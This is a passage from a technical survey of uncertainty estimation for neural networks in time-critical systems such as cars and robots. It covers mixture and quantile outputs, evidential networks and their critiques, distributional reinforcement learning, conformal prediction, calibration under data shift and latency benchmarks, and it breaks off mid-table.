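A single normal curve also cannot represent a choice between two alternatives. At the fork where half of drivers steer left and half steer right, suppose the angles cluster around 20° to either side, with a standard deviation of 2° in each cluster. The best single normal curve is centred on straight ahead and has a standard deviation of 20.1°. A mixture output avoids this by combining $K$ normal curves, each with its own weight, mean and variance:

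$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k(x)\,\mathcal{N}\bigl(y;\,\mu_k(x),\,\sigma_k^2(x)\bigr)$$

Training again minimises the NLL. With two components, the average NLL at the fork is 2.81, compared with 4.42 for the single curve, and almost no probability remains on the divider. Tail probabilities still have a formula, because the chance of an outcome beyond some line is the weighted sum of the components' chances. The designer has to choose $K$ and usually sets a minimum variance. Without this minimum, a component can shrink onto a single training example and make that example's likelihood arbitrarily high.

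### Quantiles and the pinball loss

Quantile regression makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The network outputs a value $q$ that the outcome should stay below with a chosen probability $\tau$, and training minimises the pinball loss:

$$\rho_\tau(y,q)=\begin{cases}\tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y\ge q\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y<q\end{cases}$$

This is the newsvendor's cost with $c_u=\tau$ and $c_o=1-\tau$, so the best output is the $\tau$ quantile.

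Suppose five pedestrians took 3, 4, 5, 7 and 12 seconds to cross a road, and the network should output the 75% quantile. Predicting 5 seconds gives a total loss of 0.25 × (2 + 1) + 0.75 × (2 + 7) = 7.5. Predicting 7 seconds gives 6, the lowest possible total, and predicting 12 seconds gives 7.25. If the slowest pedestrian had taken 60 seconds instead of 12, the best prediction would still be 7 seconds. A few extreme records therefore have little effect on the quantile, but the quantile doesn't show how bad the outcomes beyond it are.

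One network can output several quantiles, for example at 5%, 50% and 95%. Each has its own loss, so for some inputs the network may put the 50% quantile above the 95% quantile, which cannot happen in a real distribution. A designer can prevent this by making the network output the lowest quantile followed by a series of positive gaps. Estimating extreme quantiles takes a lot of data, because only about ten of 10,000 training examples lie beyond the 99.9% quantile, the level that matches the braking threshold of 0.001.

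Mean-variance, mixture and quantile outputs all capture mainly aleatoric uncertainty. Training fits the output to the spread of outcomes in the data, and the fit gets closer as the data grow. The loss does not directly constrain the output for unfamiliar inputs. A network trained on very few people on crutches may give such a person a standard deviation of 0.3 m because it learned that figure from other pedestrians. An ensemble of such networks adds an epistemic term, but each prediction then requires several passes.

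### Evidential networks

Evidential networks are also meant to estimate epistemic uncertainty in a single pass. For each of $K$ classes, the network outputs a non-negative number $e_k$, called the evidence for that class. These numbers set the parameters $\alpha_k=e_k+1$ of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of class probabilities. With two classes, this is the Beta distribution from the Thompson sampling example, with the evidence in place of the counts of successes and failures. If $S$ is the sum of the $\alpha_k$, the predicted probability of class $k$ is $\alpha_k/S$. *probly* (2026) measures epistemic uncertainty by the vacuity, $K/S$.

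A network with no evidence for either of two classes gives each a probability of 50%, with a vacuity of 1. With evidence of 49 for each, the probabilities are still 50%, but the vacuity is 0.02. The car could then use the vacuity to distinguish a pedestrian the network has no evidence about from one who is undecided.

The difficulty is in teaching the network how much evidence to report. The usual loss is the squared error averaged over the Dirichlet distribution. For a label $y$, with $y_k$ equal to 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, Hayta, Laus and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning*, write it as

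$$\sum_k\bigl(y_k-\hat p_k\bigr)^2+\sum_k\frac{\hat p_k(1-\hat p_k)}{S+1}$$

where $\hat p_k=\alpha_k/S$. For any given probabilities, the loss falls as $S$ grows, whatever the amount of data. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, illustrate the problem with a coin. If it lands heads 3 times in 10, the exact posterior, starting from no preference, is Beta(4, 8), which has an average loss of 0.456. A Beta(300, 700) distribution implies about a thousand tosses, yet its loss is only 0.420. Training therefore favours unlimited confidence after any number of tosses.

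In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) argue that a network trained to output a distribution over probabilities has no true level of ignorance in the data to match. A predicted probability of heads, by contrast, can be compared with coin tosses, which reveal the true probability over time. A proper scoring rule gives the best expected score for stating the true probability, but they found that the losses in use have no such property for distributions over probabilities.

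In practice, designers add a penalty, with weight $\lambda$, that keeps the Dirichlet distribution close to a flat one. This prevents the collapse, but the penalty then sets the uncertainty. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, work out the best possible output for versions that use the log-likelihood instead of the squared error. If $\eta_k(x)$ is the true probability of class $k$, the ideal output is

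$$\alpha_k(x)=1+\frac{\eta_k(x)}{\lambda}$$

The ideal output does not depend on the number of training examples. For a true probability of 30% and $\lambda=0.1$, it is Beta(4, 8), the exact posterior after ten tosses, even if the network has trained on a million. With $\lambda=0.01$ it is Beta(31, 71). When Shen and colleagues trained evidential networks on growing amounts of real data, accuracy rose but the reported epistemic uncertainty hardly changed. Shen and colleagues also point out an error in earlier proofs by Bengs and colleagues, which treated the entropy of a distribution concentrated on one point as zero instead of minus infinity, but the two groups reach similar conclusions.

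Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, extend the criticism to continuous outcomes and counts. They argue that the output should match how much predictions would vary if the network were retrained on fresh samples of the same size, and find that it does not. As with fixed-rate dropout, the scores can still help rank inputs, but they do not suit Thompson sampling because the spread of the draws never shrinks.

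### Replies and newer versions

Some defenders accept the criticism and rename the output. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, interpret the evidence as counts in a generalised form of Bayes' rule. They note that an evidential network uses a single setting of the weights instead of a posterior over them, so it cannot represent ignorance about the weights. They call the remaining uncertainty "distributional uncertainty" and agree that it need not vanish with infinite data. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which estimates the relevance of search results from clicks, treats the method as a heuristic and relies on a penalty and early stopping to keep the distribution from collapsing.

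Hayta and colleagues question whether the special loss is necessary. They show that when the evidence is large, the loss is close to an ordinary one evaluated at the mean probabilities, and that a standard classifier is a special case of the simplified method. On recordings of spoken commands, the simplified versions were about as good as the original at deciding which inputs to leave unanswered. An ordinary loss depends only on the ratios $\alpha_k/S$, so doubling every $\alpha_k$ leaves it unchanged, and the labels do not directly constrain the total evidence.

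*Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (Yoon and Kim, 2025) replaces the Dirichlet with a mixture of Dirichlets, still computed in one pass. For a handwritten digit that could be a 4 or a 9, the mixture can put probability near both "certainly a 4" and "certainly a 9". A standard evidential network often gave ambiguous digits as much epistemic uncertainty as pictures of clothing, which it had never seen, while the mixture model separated the two. Yoon and Kim also report that the mixture model's epistemic uncertainty falls as the data grow, which is the behaviour the critics found missing. However, the evidence for this is experimental, and the loss still compares each prediction with a single label.

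In *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning*, Ni, Houssineau and colleagues (2026) start from possibility theory, which rates how far the data rule out each hypothesis and does not require the ratings to sum to one. They derive a loss that takes about ten lines of code. The derivation assumes that a large network can fit any one example without affecting its fit to the others. The training target for each example therefore depends only on that example's label, not on how many similar examples there are.

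Both versions are good at detecting unfamiliar images. Ni and colleagues compared methods trained on small photographs of ten kinds of object, testing how well each method's epistemic uncertainty picked out photographs of house numbers. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the original evidential network scored 79.1, Yoon and Kim's version 91.2, the possibilistic version 91.7 and an ensemble 86.9. The ensemble was still the most accurate at naming the objects, at 93.8% compared with 91.2% and 92.0% for the two newer methods. An ensemble of possibilistic networks scored 94.7 on the detection task, so combining several networks still improved on the uncertainty estimate from a single pass.

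One direct remedy for the missing information, used by Shen and colleagues, is to train several networks on different subsets of the data and distil their disagreement into one evidential network. The resulting network's epistemic uncertainty shrank with more data, and the network was among the best at detecting unfamiliar images. It still predicts in one pass, but training takes many times longer.

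The other remedy is to collect two independent labels for each input. Suppose a model predicts 50% for a group of inputs. The true probability might be 50% for all of them, or 90% for half and 10% for the other half. With one label per input, about half the labels are positive in both cases. With two, both labels are positive for 25% of inputs in the first case and 41% in the second. Subtracting 0.25, the square of the average probability, from these rates gives the variance of the true probabilities, which is 0 in the first case and 0.16 in the second. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) proves that a model whose predicted mixtures of probabilities match the true ones in this way separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty correctly, on average over the inputs that receive the same prediction. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*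 (2026) studies how to measure and correct mismatches using pairs of labels. The method works for a medical scan, which two doctors can label independently, but not for predicting whether a pedestrian will step off the kerb, because each moment can be observed only once.

### The distribution of future reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called an agent, by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The agent usually learns the average return of each action, meaning the total future reward, with later rewards discounted. Distributional reinforcement learning instead learns the whole distribution of the return. If an action earns reward $r$ and leads to a state with random return $Z'$, the return of the action is

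$$Z=r+\gamma Z'$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos introduced a categorical form for deep networks in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2017). The network assigns probabilities to a fixed grid of possible returns, 51 of them in their main version.

An example of one update uses a grid of three possible returns, 0, 5 and 10. Their current probabilities are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, so the average return is 5. The agent receives a reward of 1 and reaches a state whose return is equally likely to be 0 or 10. The discount factor is 0.9.

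1. Discount the next state's returns and add the reward. The return of 0 becomes 1, and the return of 10 becomes 1 + 9 = 10.
2. Put the results back on the grid. The value 1 lies a fifth of the way from 0 to 5, so a fifth of its probability goes to 5 and the rest to 0. The target probabilities are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5.
3. Move the current probabilities part of the way to the target. A step of 10% gives 0.22, 0.55 and 0.23.

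The new average is 5.05. Ordinary learning with the same step size would give the same result, because it would move the average from 5 toward the target's average of 5.5. A deep network takes the third step by adjusting its weights to reduce the cross-entropy, which is the NLL averaged over the target probabilities.

*Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney et al., 2018) presents the quantile form, which fixes the probabilities and learns the returns. The method discounts each of the next state's quantiles, adds the reward, and uses the result as a sample in a version of the pinball loss. The range of the grid doesn't have to be chosen beforehand. The stratospheric-balloon controller among the later control experiments learned this way. In both forms, the spread is mainly aleatoric because it comes from randomness in the rewards, the environment and the agent's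 own actions.

Many robots learn with a policy network, which chooses actions, and a critic network, which estimates the returns of those actions during training. A distributional critic adds computation to training, but the deployed robot runs only the policy network, so its latency does not change. The robot also has no uncertainty estimate at run time, because the distribution was used only to train the policy. An agent that chooses actions by comparing their predicted returns must run the distributional network, but only the last layer is larger, with 51 outputs per action instead of one.

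Agents trained this way have often outperformed ordinary ones, even when they choose the action with the highest average return and ignore the rest of the distribution. Researchers disagree about why. In *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Bellemare and Castro (2019) proved that in many settings with tables or linear models the two approaches behave identically, as in the worked example. They found differences with deep networks, which suggests that the benefit comes from how predicting a distribution changes the network's internal features.

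Farebrother and colleagues (2024), in *Stop Regressing*, attribute most of the benefit to the cross-entropy loss. They trained networks with this kind of loss to predict only the average return, expressed as probabilities on a grid, and outperformed the categorical distributional method on Atari games. Rowland and colleagues (2023), in *The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation*, showed that learning quantiles can improve the estimate of the average even without a neural network. An extreme reward can shift an ordinary estimate by any amount but moves each quantile by only a limited step. These explanations can all be right in different settings, but none requires the learned distribution to be accurate. A higher score therefore does not show that the distribution's tails are safe to use for avoiding collisions.

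### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction is a wrapper that turns the output of any of these models into a range with guaranteed coverage. It does not require the model's own probabilities to be right. For a model that predicts a number, it has four steps:

1. Set aside $n$ examples that the model did not train on.
2. Compute the size of the model's error on each one and sort the errors.
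3. For 90% coverage, take the error at position $0.9\,(n+1)$, rounded up, as the margin.
4. For each new input, output the prediction plus or minus that margin.

With 999 calibration errors, the margin is the 900th smallest error (0.9 × 1,000). If that error is 0.5 m and the model places a pedestrian 1 m from the road, the range is 0.5 to 1.5 m. At run time the wrapper only adds and subtracts the stored margin, and Gillis and Trappenberg rate its overhead as negligible.

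The guarantee is that

$$P\bigl(y_{\text{new}}\in C(x_{\text{new}})\bigr)\ge 0.9$$

where $C(x_{\text{new}})$ is the range for the new input. It follows from counting. If the new example is like the 999 others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, and in 900 of those places it is no larger than the margin. The argument assumes exchangeability, which means that shuffling the 1,000 examples would not change their joint probability. Independent examples from the same source satisfy this. Successive video frames from one drive generally do not, and a controller whose actions change what it sees next can also break the assumption. Coverage can then fall below the target after a distribution shift, as the test-set experiments show.

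The 90% coverage is an average over inputs and possible calibration sets, so it isn't guaranteed for each input. As in the earlier example, a fixed margin can cover nearly every daytime journey but only about half of those at night. Random variation in the calibration set matters less. With 999 errors in the set, the wrapper's true coverage has a standard deviation of about one percentage point.

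A better model makes the ranges more useful. With a mean-variance network, the engineer can divide each error by the predicted standard deviation before sorting. If the 900th smallest ratio is 2.1, the range becomes $\mu\pm2.1\sigma$, which is wider for inputs the network predicts to be noisier. With quantile outputs, the wrapper moves both ends of the predicted interval by the same calibrated amount. For a classifier, it produces a set of labels. These ranges and sets suit the risk-averse rule that picks the action with the least bad worst case. They are much harder to use at the braking threshold. A 99.9% target requires at least 999 calibration errors, and with exactly 999, the margin is the largest error in the sample.

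### Why flow and diffusion models take longer

Flow and diffusion models can represent distributions that are too complicated for a mixture or a list of quantiles, such as the joint paths of several pedestrians and cars over the next five seconds. They do this by generating examples, and each example takes several passes. A flow model starts from random noise $x_0$, and its network outputs a velocity that shows which way to move the sample. The simplest procedure repeats the step

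$$x_{t+\Delta t}=x_t+v(x_t,t)\,\Delta t$$

until $t$ reaches 1. A diffusion model also starts from noise and removes it over a series of passes. Larger steps save time but follow the path less accurately.

With ten steps per sample and one 20 ms pass per step, a sample takes 200 ms, which is ten control periods for the humanoid robot. Each sample is only one possible future, and generating 100 of them in sequence takes 20 seconds. The 99,900 samples in the earlier estimate of a 0.001 collision risk would take about five and a half hours instead of 33 minutes. Parallel hardware can generate many samples at once, but the ten steps within each sample have to run in order.

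Estimating epistemic uncertainty multiplies the computation again. De Kruiff, Coscia and colleagues (2026), in *Flowing with Confidence*, point out that ensembles and dropout need $k$ complete paths to measure disagreement about one output. Their alternative adds learned noise to some of the network's weights and calculates how the resulting variance passes through the layers, much as a probabilistic forward pass does. It records this variance at every step of a single path, so each sample comes with a confidence score for about the usual amount of computation. Discarding low-scoring samples improved the quality of generated images and the stability of crystal structures. The score rates the reliability of one sample, so a car that needs the probability of a collision still has to generate many samples.

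## Test-set experiments: whether the estimates hold up when the data change

In a test-set experiment, researchers run a trained model on examples with known answers and score its stated probabilities or ranges against those answers. Usually no action follows from the prediction and no deadline applies. This setup makes it easy to compare many methods on identical data, but a good score shows only that the estimates were accurate on that data. The more demanding experiments use test data from a different distribution than the training data.

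### Corrupted images

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers on clean photographs and tested them on copies damaged in 16 ways, such as blurring, each at five levels of intensity. The correct label stayed the same, so a good model should have become less confident as its accuracy fell. Several later studies copied this design.

The comparison included temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfident networks. An engineer divides the network's raw scores by a constant $T$ before turning them into probabilities, and chooses the $T$ that gives the lowest NLL on held-out data. With $T=2$, a two-class score of 3 becomes 1.5, and the predicted probability drops from 95% to 82%. The division adds almost no computation at run time.

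The table lists each method's median and 75th-percentile ECE over the 80 corrupted test sets. It covers CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, 75th percentile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
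| Dropout in the last layer only | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Every method got worse as the corruption increased. Temperature scaling did well on mild corruption, but its constant came from clean images and could not adjust to damaged ones. The ensemble held up best. To test whether its larger size explained the lead, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters per layer in single networks, but this did not improve calibration under medium or strong corruption. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit.

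These results pose a problem for systems with a deadline. Dropout in the last layer only, which needs little more than one pass, was no better than an ordinary network on CIFAR-10. Full dropout used 128 passes per prediction, which would take more than 2.5 seconds if run in sequence at 20 ms each, although extra passes helped less after about the first five.

The ranking also changed with the data. On handwritten digits, variational inference had the lowest accuracy on clean images but the best probabilities under strong shift, and it was hard to get working on larger problems. In a test on 37 million advertising records, Ovadia and colleagues simulated shift by replacing categories at random. Temperature scaling made calibration worse, with a median ECE of 0.113 compared with 0.097 for the uncorrected network. In a harder test, they mixed DNA sequences from ten known classes of bacteria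 with sequences from 60 unknown ones. Among predictions made with at least 90% confidence, even the best method was right less than 65% of the time.

Zamyatin and colleagues repeated the image test on a small scale in 2026 and got similar results. At the highest level of corruption, the accuracy of a dropout network fell from 94% to 58%, and its ECE rose from 0.021 to 0.251. The deep ensemble was again the best of the four methods they compared.

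### A more faithful posterior did worse

Dropout and variational inference only approximate the posterior, so one might expect a closer approximation to cope better with shifts in the data. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* tested this with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Its CIFAR-10 experiment collected 720 sets of weights and took more computation than 60 million ordinary training passes over the data.

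On clean images, the near-exact posterior was the most accurate at 89.6%, compared with 88.5% for an ensemble of 50 networks and 83.4% for a single network. On corrupted images, its accuracy fell to 70.9%, compared with 77.0% for the ensemble and 71.0% for the single network. A much rougher sampler, which estimates each gradient from a small batch of data and skips the acceptance step, reached 78.8% on the corrupted images. These accuracies are lower than usual for this dataset because none of the networks trained on the randomly shifted and flipped copies of images that engineers normally add.

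The near-exact posterior was still slightly better than the ensemble at detecting photographs from other datasets. Recognising unfamiliar images and classifying damaged ones correctly are therefore separate abilities, and a method can improve at one while getting worse at the other. Artificially concentrating the posterior on the best-fitting weights made the predictions much more robust to noise, even though the result was no longer the posterior given by Bayes' rule. How well that rule works depends on its assumptions, including that new images arise in the same way as the training images.

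### Natural shifts and pre-trained networks

Artificial blur may be a poor guide to the changes a deployed model encounters. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, 2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with shifts that occur in practice, such as a new hospital scanner, a different staining procedure for tissue samples or wildlife cameras in new places. Ensembles of only three networks still improved calibration under shift, whichever correction the researchers combined them with.

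Their main addition concerns foundation models, large networks that other groups already trained on broad collections of images. Classifiers that started from a foundation model were better calibrated under shift than those trained from scratch, and after a further experiment they attributed this to the earlier training rather than to the size of the networks. Starting from a foundation model requires no extra passes at run time, so it is easier to meet a deadline this way than with an ensemble.

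Roschewitz and colleagues also made temperature scaling more robust by fitting the constant on ordinary held-out images plus about 10% as many photographs of unrelated textures, such as fabric. For single networks, this gave the most consistent calibration under shift, even on medical scans that look nothing like the textures, but it often made calibration worse on familiar data. For ensembles, adding the textures often made calibration worse, and the best approach was to apply ordinary temperature scaling to each member before averaging.

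Without such additions, a correction fitted to clean data can be useless after a large shift. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested classifiers of satellite images under simulated cloud. In one severe case, the ECE was 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after. Ensembles helped only partly. Replacing the last layer with a Gaussian process roughly halved the overconfidence at similar accuracy.

Whether an ensemble is worth the extra computation also depends on the task. In the *probly* benchmark of November 2026, an ordinary single network was highly competitive at choosing which ImageNet photographs to decline to classify, but deep ensembles were clearly better at detecting images from other collections. Evidential networks were among the worst at both tasks. *U-SEG* (2026), which tested many configurations for labelling the pixels of an image, found improvements of more than 10% under the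 right conditions but no reliable way to predict which configuration would produce them. *U-SEG* suggests trying a simple baseline first, in a setting where mistakes are not critical.

### Scoring estimates by the choices they support

Calibration scores don't measure whether the estimates lead to good choices. *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown* (Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek, 2018) tested this with Thompson sampling. In each round, the system saw a description of the situation, chose an option and learned the reward for that option only. Many approximate Bayesian methods that had succeeded on fixed datasets did poorly. Riquelme and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty estimates that converge slowly. On a fixed dataset, training can continue until the estimates settle, but here the system has to choose while its estimates are still wrong, and each choice determines which data it receives next.

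*probly* found a related problem in active learning, where a model repeatedly chooses which examples a person should label. On two tabular datasets, each run started with 1,000 labelled examples and added 1,000 more in each of ten rounds. Most uncertainty methods did not beat an ordinary network given labels for randomly chosen examples. None beat an ordinary network given labels for the examples where its two most likely classes were closest in probability. Selecting by total uncertainty also worked better than selecting by epistemic uncertainty, although in theory only the epistemic part shrinks with more labels. Ensembles did better on CIFAR-10, but they also did well with randomly chosen examples, so their advantage came mainly from being better classifiers.

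Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, scored uncertainty by how well it selects work for a human reviewer. A network marked the blood vessels in photographs of the retina, and a rule then either accepted each pixel or deferred it. The measure of success was

$$\frac{e_{\text{before}}-e_{\text{after}}}{e_{\text{before}}}$$

where $e_{\text{before}}$ is the error rate over all pixels and $e_{\text{after}}$ is the error rate among the accepted ones. Deferring pixels at random would score about zero.

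Maganti compared two ways of estimating uncertainty, Monte Carlo dropout with 30 passes and test-time augmentation, which runs the network on flipped and rotated copies of the image, undoes those changes in the outputs and measures how much the outputs differ. With six copies, test-time augmentation gave a randomly chosen wrong pixel a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one 88% of the time, compared with 72% for dropout, and it needed a fifth of the passes.

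The deferral rule also mattered. The best combination set a separate threshold for each image and cut the error rate by about 80% while deferring 25% of pixels, which left about 15% of all errors among the accepted pixels. The worst combination cut the error rate by less than a third as much. Another rule multiplied the uncertainty $u$ by $1-c$, where $c$ is the network's confidence in its answer. At an uncertainty of 0.2, a pixel with 55% confidence scores 0.09 and one with 95% confidence scores 0.01, so the borderline pixel goes to the reviewer first. This rule cut the error rate by 55% while deferring only 12% of pixels.

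Temperature scaling did not improve deferral. Maganti concludes that calibration is the wrong target, which is largely right when a reviewer has time to check a fixed share of pixels. Rescaling a network's scores changes the probabilities but not their order, so the same pixels go to the reviewer. The braking rule, however, depends on the probability's actual value. The experiment had no human reviewer, and Maganti notes that scattered single pixels may be impractical for a person to check.

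### Coverage on unfamiliar staircases

Ranges can fail when the data change, just as probabilities can. *ELLIPSE* (Dong, Chung and colleagues, 2026) measured this for a four-legged robot that climbs stairs. An evidential network uses a laser scan to predict five waypoints, 0.5 m apart, and draws an ellipse around each that should contain the true waypoint 90% of the time.

The raw ellipses were too small on new staircases, so Dong and colleagues recalibrated them. For example, if the network's nominal 97% ellipse contained only 90% of the true waypoints in the calibration data, the robot would use the 97% ellipse whenever it needed a 90% one. They fitted this correction on two staircases that the network had not trained on and measured coverage on two others.

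The calibration recordings came from people steering the robot along sensible paths. When the robot steers itself, small errors take it to positions and angles that no demonstration contains, so Dong and colleagues generated artificial scans from viewpoints displaced up to 20 cm to the side and turned by up to 30°. The table shows results from recordings of the robot climbing by itself. The area refers to the ellipse around the nearest waypoint.

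| Training data | Calibration data | Correction | Coverage, nearest waypoint | Coverage, all five waypoints | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Demonstrations | Fixed | 49% | 49–73% | 0.06 m² |
| Demonstrations | Displaced views added | Fixed | 73% | 73–91% | 0.22 m² |
| Displaced views added | Displaced views added | Fixed | 84% | 84–92% | 0.10 m² |
| Demonstrations | Demonstrations | Updated during use | 86% | 86–88% | 0.30 m² |

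A planner that relied on the nominal figure in the first row would allow for the nearest waypoint falling outside its ellipse one time in ten, but this happened about half the time. Adding displaced views to the calibration data alone raised coverage by enlarging the ellipses. Adding them to the training data as well gave higher coverage with ellipses of less than half the area, because the network then made smaller errors and better predicted where they would occur.

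This solution works only for shifts that researchers anticipate. Dong and colleagues could simulate the effect of the robot's sideways drift because they knew it would happen.

### Adjusting the range after each miss

When engineers know how the mix of cases will change, they can reweight the calibration examples. If 80% of the calibration journeys took place by day but half of future journeys will, each daytime error gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each night-time error a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026) notes that this weighting keeps coverage valid if these ratios can be estimated. Reweighting can't correct for conditions that are missing from the calibration data.

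Adaptive conformal methods, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, do not need to know how the data will change. They adjust the range after seeing each outcome. Gibbs and Candès adjust the coverage level that the method aims for, but a simpler version adjusts the margin $q$ directly. For 90% coverage,

$$q_{t+1}=q_t+\eta\,(m_t-0.1)$$

where $m_t$ is 1 if the true value fell outside the range and 0 otherwise. With a step size $\eta$ of 0.1 m, each miss widens the margin by 9 cm and each success narrows it by 1 cm. The two balance when one case in ten is a miss.

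The guarantee follows from adding up the steps. Suppose no error ever exceeds $B$. Once the margin is larger than $B$ there are no misses, so it shrinks, and if it falls below zero every case is a miss, so it grows. The margin therefore stays within an interval of length $B+\eta$, which gives

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}m_t-0.1\right|\le\frac{B+\eta}{\eta\,T}$$

This holds for any sequence of data, even if the data are not exchangeable. If $B$ is 2 m, the share of misses over 1,000 forecasts must lie between 7.9% and 12.1%. Over 50 forecasts, which is one second at 50 Hz, the bound allows up to 52%.

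The misses can also cluster when the forecasts suddenly get worse. Suppose the margin is 0.5 m and the errors in a pedestrian's predicted position jump to 1.4 m. The margin catches up only after ten recorded misses. If each forecast is for one second ahead, the car makes 50 forecasts before it can check the first bad one, so about 60 in a row have margins that are too narrow. In the 1.2 seconds this takes, a car at 50 km/h travels almost 17 m. A larger step size would shorten the delay but make the margin fluctuate more in normal conditions.

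Some systems never receive the feedback. The last row of the staircase table comes from an online conformal method that keeps a separate threshold for each waypoint. Dong and colleagues gave it the true waypoints as it ran, but a working robot would get them only if a person labelled them.

Even without any shift, coverage on individual inputs can fall well below the average. *probly* measured this for four conformal methods on images that many people had labelled, and used the spread of their labels to estimate the true probabilities for each image. On pictures of mouse bone, all four methods had about 90% coverage overall, but their label sets reached 90% coverage on only 74% to 79% of individual images.

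### Recht's objection

In *Unimaginative Uncertainty*, Recht (2026) argues that researchers have reduced uncertainty to error bars, which miss most of what is uncertain. Forecasters usually build a range by assuming a bell curve, running simulations or collecting the sizes of past errors. The probability attached to the range depends on a chain of modelling decisions that nobody can verify, and no further error bar accounts for mistakes in that chain. Recht writes mainly about economic forecasts, where a government can rarely decide what to do from a 95% range for growth. Recht thinks people would do better to work out beforehand what to do if the forecast is wrong and how to recover.

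The staircase results support part of this objection, because errors recorded during careful demonstrations were poor predictors of errors in use. Recht remarks that a good engineer will simply double the error bars. The second row of the table nearly tests that advice. Recalibration made the ellipse for the nearest waypoint about 1.9 times as long and as wide, but coverage was still only 73%.

Even an estimate that is wrong as a probability can show which cases need care. When Maganti applied the retina network to two collections of images from other sources, its vessel maps became noticeably less accurate, but its uncertainty scores were higher for wrong pixels than for correct ones more than 83% of the time. A system can use such a ranking to trigger a cautious action in the most doubtful cases, but someone still has to design that action, which is the kind of planning Recht wants.

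A ranking does not show how many cases need caution, though. Suppose a car slows above an uncertainty threshold that flags 10% of scenes on clear days. In fog, the same threshold could flag nearly every scene, or hardly any if the network stays as confident as before. A network can stay that confident even when it is wrong, since many of the wrong answers in the bacteria experiment came with more than 90% confidence.

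## Timing experiments: what the methods cost on real hardware

The test-set experiments scored uncertainty estimates without timing them. So far, each method's running time has been estimated by multiplying its number of forward passes by an assumed 20 ms. On real hardware, the time per pass depends on the processor, the software and how many inputs are processed at once, so the number of passes only roughly predicts whether an answer will meet its deadline.

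### How to time one prediction

Gomez Fernandez, Mendez-Rial and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Edge Inference Strategies for Deep Learning Models in Industrial Machine Vision*, timed ordinary vision networks, not uncertainty methods, but their procedure suits any system that handles one urgent input at a time:

1. Give the network a single input per run, which engineers call a batch size of one.
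2. Discard the first ten runs, which are much slower because the software is still starting up.
3. Wait for the graphics processor (GPU) to finish before stopping the clock. A program hands work to the GPU and moves on at once, so without this wait the timer would record little more than the handover.
4. Continue to 1,000 runs and report the mean and standard deviation of the last 990.

On the Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for robots and industrial machines, the object detector YOLOv8 took 20.8 ms per image with PyTorch, a common research framework. It took 10.6 ms with TensorRT, software that optimises networks for Nvidia's chips. An ensemble of five networks of that size, run in sequence, would take about 104 ms with PyTorch and 53 ms with TensorRT. On one desktop GPU, switching to TensorRT made the detector five times faster. But Grounding DINO, a network that finds objects from a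 written description, ran 1.6 to 2.1 times slower with TensorRT than with PyTorch on the desktop GPUs.

A framework with a lower average latency can still miss more deadlines. On an Intel Xeon processor, YOLOv8 averaged 38.6 ms with ONNX Runtime and 48.7 ms with PyTorch, but the standard deviations were 7.0 ms and 1.7 ms. If the latencies were normally distributed and the deadline were 55 ms, ONNX Runtime would miss about 1% of deadlines and PyTorch about 0.01%, so ONNX Runtime would be late roughly 90 times as often.

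Real latencies often have a longer tail than a bell curve, so an engineer should measure the slowest runs directly. That takes many runs, because only about ten of 990 fall in the slowest 1% and about one in the slowest 0.1%. The procedure also doesn't time image preparation or the processing of the network's output, both of which use part of a car's deadline. Discarding the start-up runs is reasonable for a detector that runs all day, but it leaves out the delay after a restart.

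### Operation counts and batched runs

Many comparisons of uncertainty methods count arithmetic operations instead of measuring time. Lafage and colleagues did this for a network that classifies time series. The table shows their results on Cricket Z, a set of motion-sensor recordings of cricket umpires' signals.

| Method | Operations per prediction (billions) | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
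| Plain network | 3.71 | 88.2% | 0.036 |
| Packed-Ensembles, 4 members | 3.73 | 88.6% | 0.106 |
| MIMO, 4 members | 3.78 | 86.6% | 0.081 |
| Deep ensemble, 4 members | 14.83 | 87.3% | 0.080 |
| BatchEnsemble, 4 members | 14.83 | 87.2% | 0.092 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 10 passes | 37.09 | 88.4% | 0.078 |
| Variational inference, 16 passes | 59.34 | 88.1% | 0.057 |

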